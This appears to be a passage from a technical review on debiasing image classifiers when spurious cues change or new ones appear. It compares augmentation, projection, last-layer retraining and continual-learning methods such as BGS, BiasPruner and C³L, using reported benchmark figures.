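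The second step needs no labels. The program starts from the old frequencies, computes the adjusted probabilities for all the new pictures, averages them to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

Sun and colleagues varied the correlation in new sets of coloured digits and chest X-rays. The ordinary model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the performance of models trained to ignore the cue stayed level. The adapted models beat both, and did best where the correlation was strong in either direction. But the method needs cue labels for training, and it assumes that each group looks the same as before, so it can't deal with changes such as yellow grass or a new watermark.

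Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to unlabelled data after deployment. Most methods rely on rules of thumb, such as making the model's answers more confident. The method in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) improved average accuracy over the next-best method by 4.5% on coloured digits and 1.4% on Waterbirds. Each of those datasets has a single shift between training and test, so the results give little evidence of how the method would handle a bias that keeps changing.

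### When the same cue looks different

Suppose two numbers describe the background, one for its colour and one for its texture. In the old photographs, grass is (2, 0) and sand is (−2, 0), so projecting out the colour direction removes the cue. After the drought, grass is (1.73, 1) and sand is (−1.73, −1). Both vectors still have length 2, so the cue is as strong as before, but its direction has turned by 30 degrees. Projecting out the colour direction now leaves 1 for grass and −1 for sand, half the original length.

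Projecting out the old direction leaves a fraction sin θ of a cue that has turned by an angle θ. This is 17% at 10 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. If each number in the representation also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier could still recognise the background 84% of the time from the half left at 30 degrees, compared with 98% from the full cue.

The remaining half is harmless as long as the final classifier ignores texture. It becomes a problem if the classifier already uses texture for something else, such as recognizing fur, or if someone refits the last layer on new photographs in which cows mostly stand on yellow grass.

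Augmentation has the same weakness, though it is harder to calculate. A model trained on cows pasted onto green grass and pale sand has learned to ignore those two backgrounds, but it may not ignore yellow grass. Pasting the animals onto a wide range of backgrounds would probably help, just as projecting out several directions would.

### When a second cue appears

A program that swaps image backgrounds but leaves watermarks in place does not weaken a new watermark's correlation with the label. If the watermark matches the label in 90% of the original images, it also matches in 90% of the edited copies.

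Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Swapping backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background no longer helped to counteract the watermark. Editing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test, Alavi added eight artificial cues to small pictures of cats and dogs and edited only four of the cues. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the unedited cues were misleading, so the network had learned to ignore some cues but not cues in general.

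Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compared a wider range of methods on UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object beside each car. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the background, the object or both don't match the label.

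| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F augmentation | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
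| Last-layer retraining, object labels | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, both kinds of label | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes patches of one picture into another, made the model rely far more on the background. CF+F, which edits cues of a known type, nearly removed the reliance on the object. Li and colleagues count CF+F as also worsening the background problem, but only by 0.7 points, a small change, and it reduced the accuracy drop when both cues mislead by 50 points. Last-layer retraining helped less, even with labels for both cues, and with labels for only one cue it increased reliance on the other.

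EIIL corrects whichever cue its reference model has learned most strongly. The reference model learns the background and object cues at different times, so EIIL's results depend on when that model stops training. After one pass, the model's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, combines the two remedies. It applies a different image edit for each known cue and trains a separate last layer on each type of edit. Another classifier estimates which type of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. Users don't have to label examples, but they must name every cue and write an edit for it.

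A cue in ImageNet went unnoticed for more than a decade, until Li and colleagues found that many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut the accuracy of a standard network from 76.1% to 49.4%. When Li and colleagues refitted only the last layer, training on watermarked pictures reduced the drop in accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8.

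Repainting pictures in other styles reduced the network's reliance on texture but seemed to increase its reliance on the watermark. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points with the repainting and 30 without it, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference amounts to three pictures. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that correcting one cue can increase reliance on another.

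### Learning tasks in sequence

In continual learning, one model learns a series of tasks, usually with little or no access to data from earlier ones. Training on a new task tends to erase what the model learned before, so methods must balance stability (keeping old knowledge) against plasticity (learning new things). *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) studies how continual learning affects biases.

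Their main dataset contains small pictures of 100 kinds of object, divided into ten tasks with ten classes each. In a biased task, half the classes appear mostly in colour and the other half mostly in grey, with a skew of up to 99%. To measure the bias, they took the test pictures that the model classified correctly, switched each between colour and grey, and counted how many the model then misclassified.

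The first experiments used sequences of two tasks. When only the first task was biased, the model was also biased on the second. Methods designed to prevent forgetting made this worse, because they preserve the bias along with the rest of what the model has learned. Bias also spread back to the first task when only the second was biased, and methods that favoured new learning did worst in this case. PackNet, which freezes the part of the network used for each finished task, avoids this backward spread entirely.

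Results on other data were less uniform. With faces, simple fine-tuning on the second task sometimes removed the first task's bias. With ImageNet pictures, adding a watermark made 16.3% of correct answers on the second task wrong if the first task had included cartons, and 13.8% if it had not. Bias also spread backward, from the second task to the first. When the second task included cartons, the watermark changed the model's answer to "carton" on 5.7% of the first task's pictures. However, the watermark made 29.4% of correct answers on the first task wrong whether or not the second task included cartons, because the model's general preference for recently learned classes hid the spread of the bias.

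Longer sequences showed the same pattern. A colour bias in the first of ten tasks was still measurable after nine unbiased ones. In sequences of five tasks, the bias on the last task grew with the number of biased tasks before it. Different biases also accumulated. After one task that linked age to gender and another that linked age to smiling, the model was more biased in both respects on a third, unbiased task.

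Waiting until someone detects a bias and then retraining the model can make it forget earlier tasks. When Lee and colleagues retrained a model with Group DRO after a biased second task, the bias on that task fell, but accuracy on the first task dropped sharply because of this forgetting.

They therefore proposed group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS), which applies the idea of DFR to a sequence of tasks. During training, BGS stores a small set of pictures, with equal numbers from every class and group as far as possible. After the final task, it refits only the last layer on this set. The table shows averages over ten tasks with random bias levels and 2,000 stored pictures (20 per class).

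| Method | Accuracy, before → after BGS | Bias, before → after BGS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% → 47.4% | 52.0% → 30.4% |
| EWC, which protects important weights | 35.6% → 49.3% | 46.7% → 28.5% |
| PackNet | 47.5% → 49.4% | 34.0% → 29.2% |
| Replay of stored pictures | 60.8% → 65.0% | 25.5% → 17.6% |
| LwF, which preserves earlier outputs | 59.6% → 66.9% | 28.0% → 16.8% |

BGS reduced the bias in every case. Much of the accuracy gain probably comes from training on the old classes again, especially for fine-tuning, which had forgotten most of them. On eight tasks with faces, BGS narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women by four to seven points and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the gap varied so much between runs that this result is uncertain.

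BGS needs a group label for every incoming picture, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying representation can stay biased. BGS also balances its stored set only for the cue that someone chose to label. If another cue, such as a watermark, turns out to matter later, someone has to relabel the stored pictures, and the discarded ones may no longer be available.

### A different cue in every task

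Lee and colleagues mostly repeat the same bias at different strengths. In *Where is the Truth?* (2024), Busch, Kamath and colleagues instead give each task its own spurious cue. Their artificial pictures each show four objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if these include a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, a blue object appears in every "yes" picture and in none of the others. The cue is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

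In one version of the dataset, each cue appears only in its own task. The rule "blue, metal or large" then classifies every training picture correctly without referring to the sphere or the cube, so a model can learn the wrong rule even if it forgets nothing. In the other version, the cues also appear in other tasks. For example, some "no" pictures in the second task contain blue objects. A network trained on all three tasks together then learns the correct rule, because no cue is reliable across them.

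Training on the same tasks one after another can still fail, even if the network continues to train on all the earlier pictures, because it has already learned to rely on a cue before the exceptions arrive. This is a reason to restart training after a change instead of continuing from the old weights. Restarting also worked better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

### Continual learning without bias labels

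In *BiasPruner*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) try to remove the bias from each task as it arrives, without labels for the cue. Like LfF, their method starts by training a network with a loss that favours easy examples. It then measures how much the activation of each unit (a feature detector) varies from place to place within a picture, and scores the unit by its average variation on easy pictures minus its average on hard ones. It removes the 60% of units with the highest scores, fine-tunes the rest with extra weight on hard examples, and freezes them. Training on the next task can use these frozen units but can't change them.

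BiasPruner reached 51.2% accuracy on photographs of 114 skin conditions, split into six tasks with skin tone as the cue. The best continual-learning methods combined with resampling or reweighting, which change the balance of the training data, reached 50.1% and 50.8%. BiasPruner's diagnoses were also spread more evenly across skin tones. FairDisCo, which uses skin-tone labels and learns each task separately, reached 54.8%.

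Pruning units by their bias scores contributed surprisingly little. When Bayasi and colleagues removed random units instead, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on these photographs, and by 1.6 and 0.9 points on two other medical datasets. Leaving out the extra weight on hard examples lowered it by 3.1 to 6.6 points. The method was not entirely label-free in practice, because they chose which model weights to keep partly by a fairness score on validation data, which requires labels for the cue.

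*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, October 2026) takes the opposite approach by specifying what the model should rely on. Some earlier methods store heatmaps of the pixels behind the model's decisions and train the model to keep producing similar ones. If a stored heatmap shows the model relying on the background, this training preserves the mistake.

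Their method, C³L, gets its targets from elsewhere. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation program marks them in up to 1,000 stored pictures. A term in the training loss then rewards the model for basing its decisions on the marked regions. The relevance of all pixels adds up to roughly the class score *s*, so if the marked regions account for a share ρ, the background's relevance is about

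*s*(1 − ρ).

With a score of 10, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the background's relevance from 6 to 2. But if the score also rises to 30, the background's relevance stays at 6, so raising ρ does not always lower it.

C³L doesn't require labels for concepts or biases, but it needs a language model with accurate information about what each class looks like, and the cue has to lie outside the marked regions. It should therefore do little about colour versus grey, which affects the whole picture. Elisha and colleagues report that C³L reached 60.5% accuracy on the skin photographs, compared with 58.1% for BiasPruner and 56.9% for BGS. On ImageNet pictures with added noise as the cue, C³L reached 64.2%, BiasPruner 48.5% and BGS 51.4%. These comparisons cover only accuracy. C³L also forgot less than other methods on ordinary benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from reduced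 bias.

### Noticing a change and repairing the model

The table shows what each remedy requires when a cue changes its appearance or a new one emerges.

| Remedy | Cue looks different | New cue appears | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that change the cue | New edits, then retraining | A new kind of edit, then retraining | The person who designs the edits |
| Edits that change the label, or mismatched pairs | New examples under the same instructions, then retraining | The same | Someone who sees that accuracy has fallen |
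| Projection | New cue labels and a refitted direction | Labels for the new cue and an additional direction | The person who labels the cue |
| Last-layer retraining | A new balanced set and a refitted layer | New group labels, a new balanced set and a refitted layer | The person who labels the groups |
| Methods that infer the bias, such as EIIL or BiasPruner | Another run on new data | Another run on new data | Someone who sees that accuracy has fallen |

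Refitting a direction or a last layer takes minutes, so the representation methods are usually quicker to update once the labels exist. Getting the labels may take longer, and somebody must identify a new cue before it can be labeled. Augmentation that changes the label doesn't require its editors to know the cue.

Accuracy on held-out data from the original source won't reveal a change, and new data without labels may not either. Alavi's program looks for cues by comparing pictures the model classifies confidently with those it gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. A language model uses the differences to generate guesses, such as "water in the background". The program then edits the suspected cue and checks whether the model's score changes more than it does after an irrelevant edit. The program found both the background and the watermark in the modified Waterbirds. In one run,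 it found the watermark only after it had corrected the background, so a single search can miss a cue.

The check also has to measure changes in the score, not just in the answer. With eight cues, changing one rarely altered the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted altered answers found no cues in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight.

Finding the cue is easier than editing it. With exact edits from a prepared library, Alavi's program reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 86.9% for last-layer retraining with group labels. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 72.0%. On the two versions of Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, 14% to 43% of the accepted edits actually changed the type of background. When no prepared edit covers a cue, labeling a balanced set might therefore work better.

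The biases in that comparison, however, stay fixed. None of these studies compares data augmentation with representation-level debiasing on the same changing bias. Bayasi and colleagues come closest by comparing their method with resampling and reweighting, but neither of those techniques adds edited or generated examples, and the cue stays the same across all tasks in each of their three datasets. The experiments by the Bayasi, Lee and Busch groups also use artificial sequences, with no data ordered by date. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that methods are difficult to compare directly because they make different assumptions about the data and the cue.
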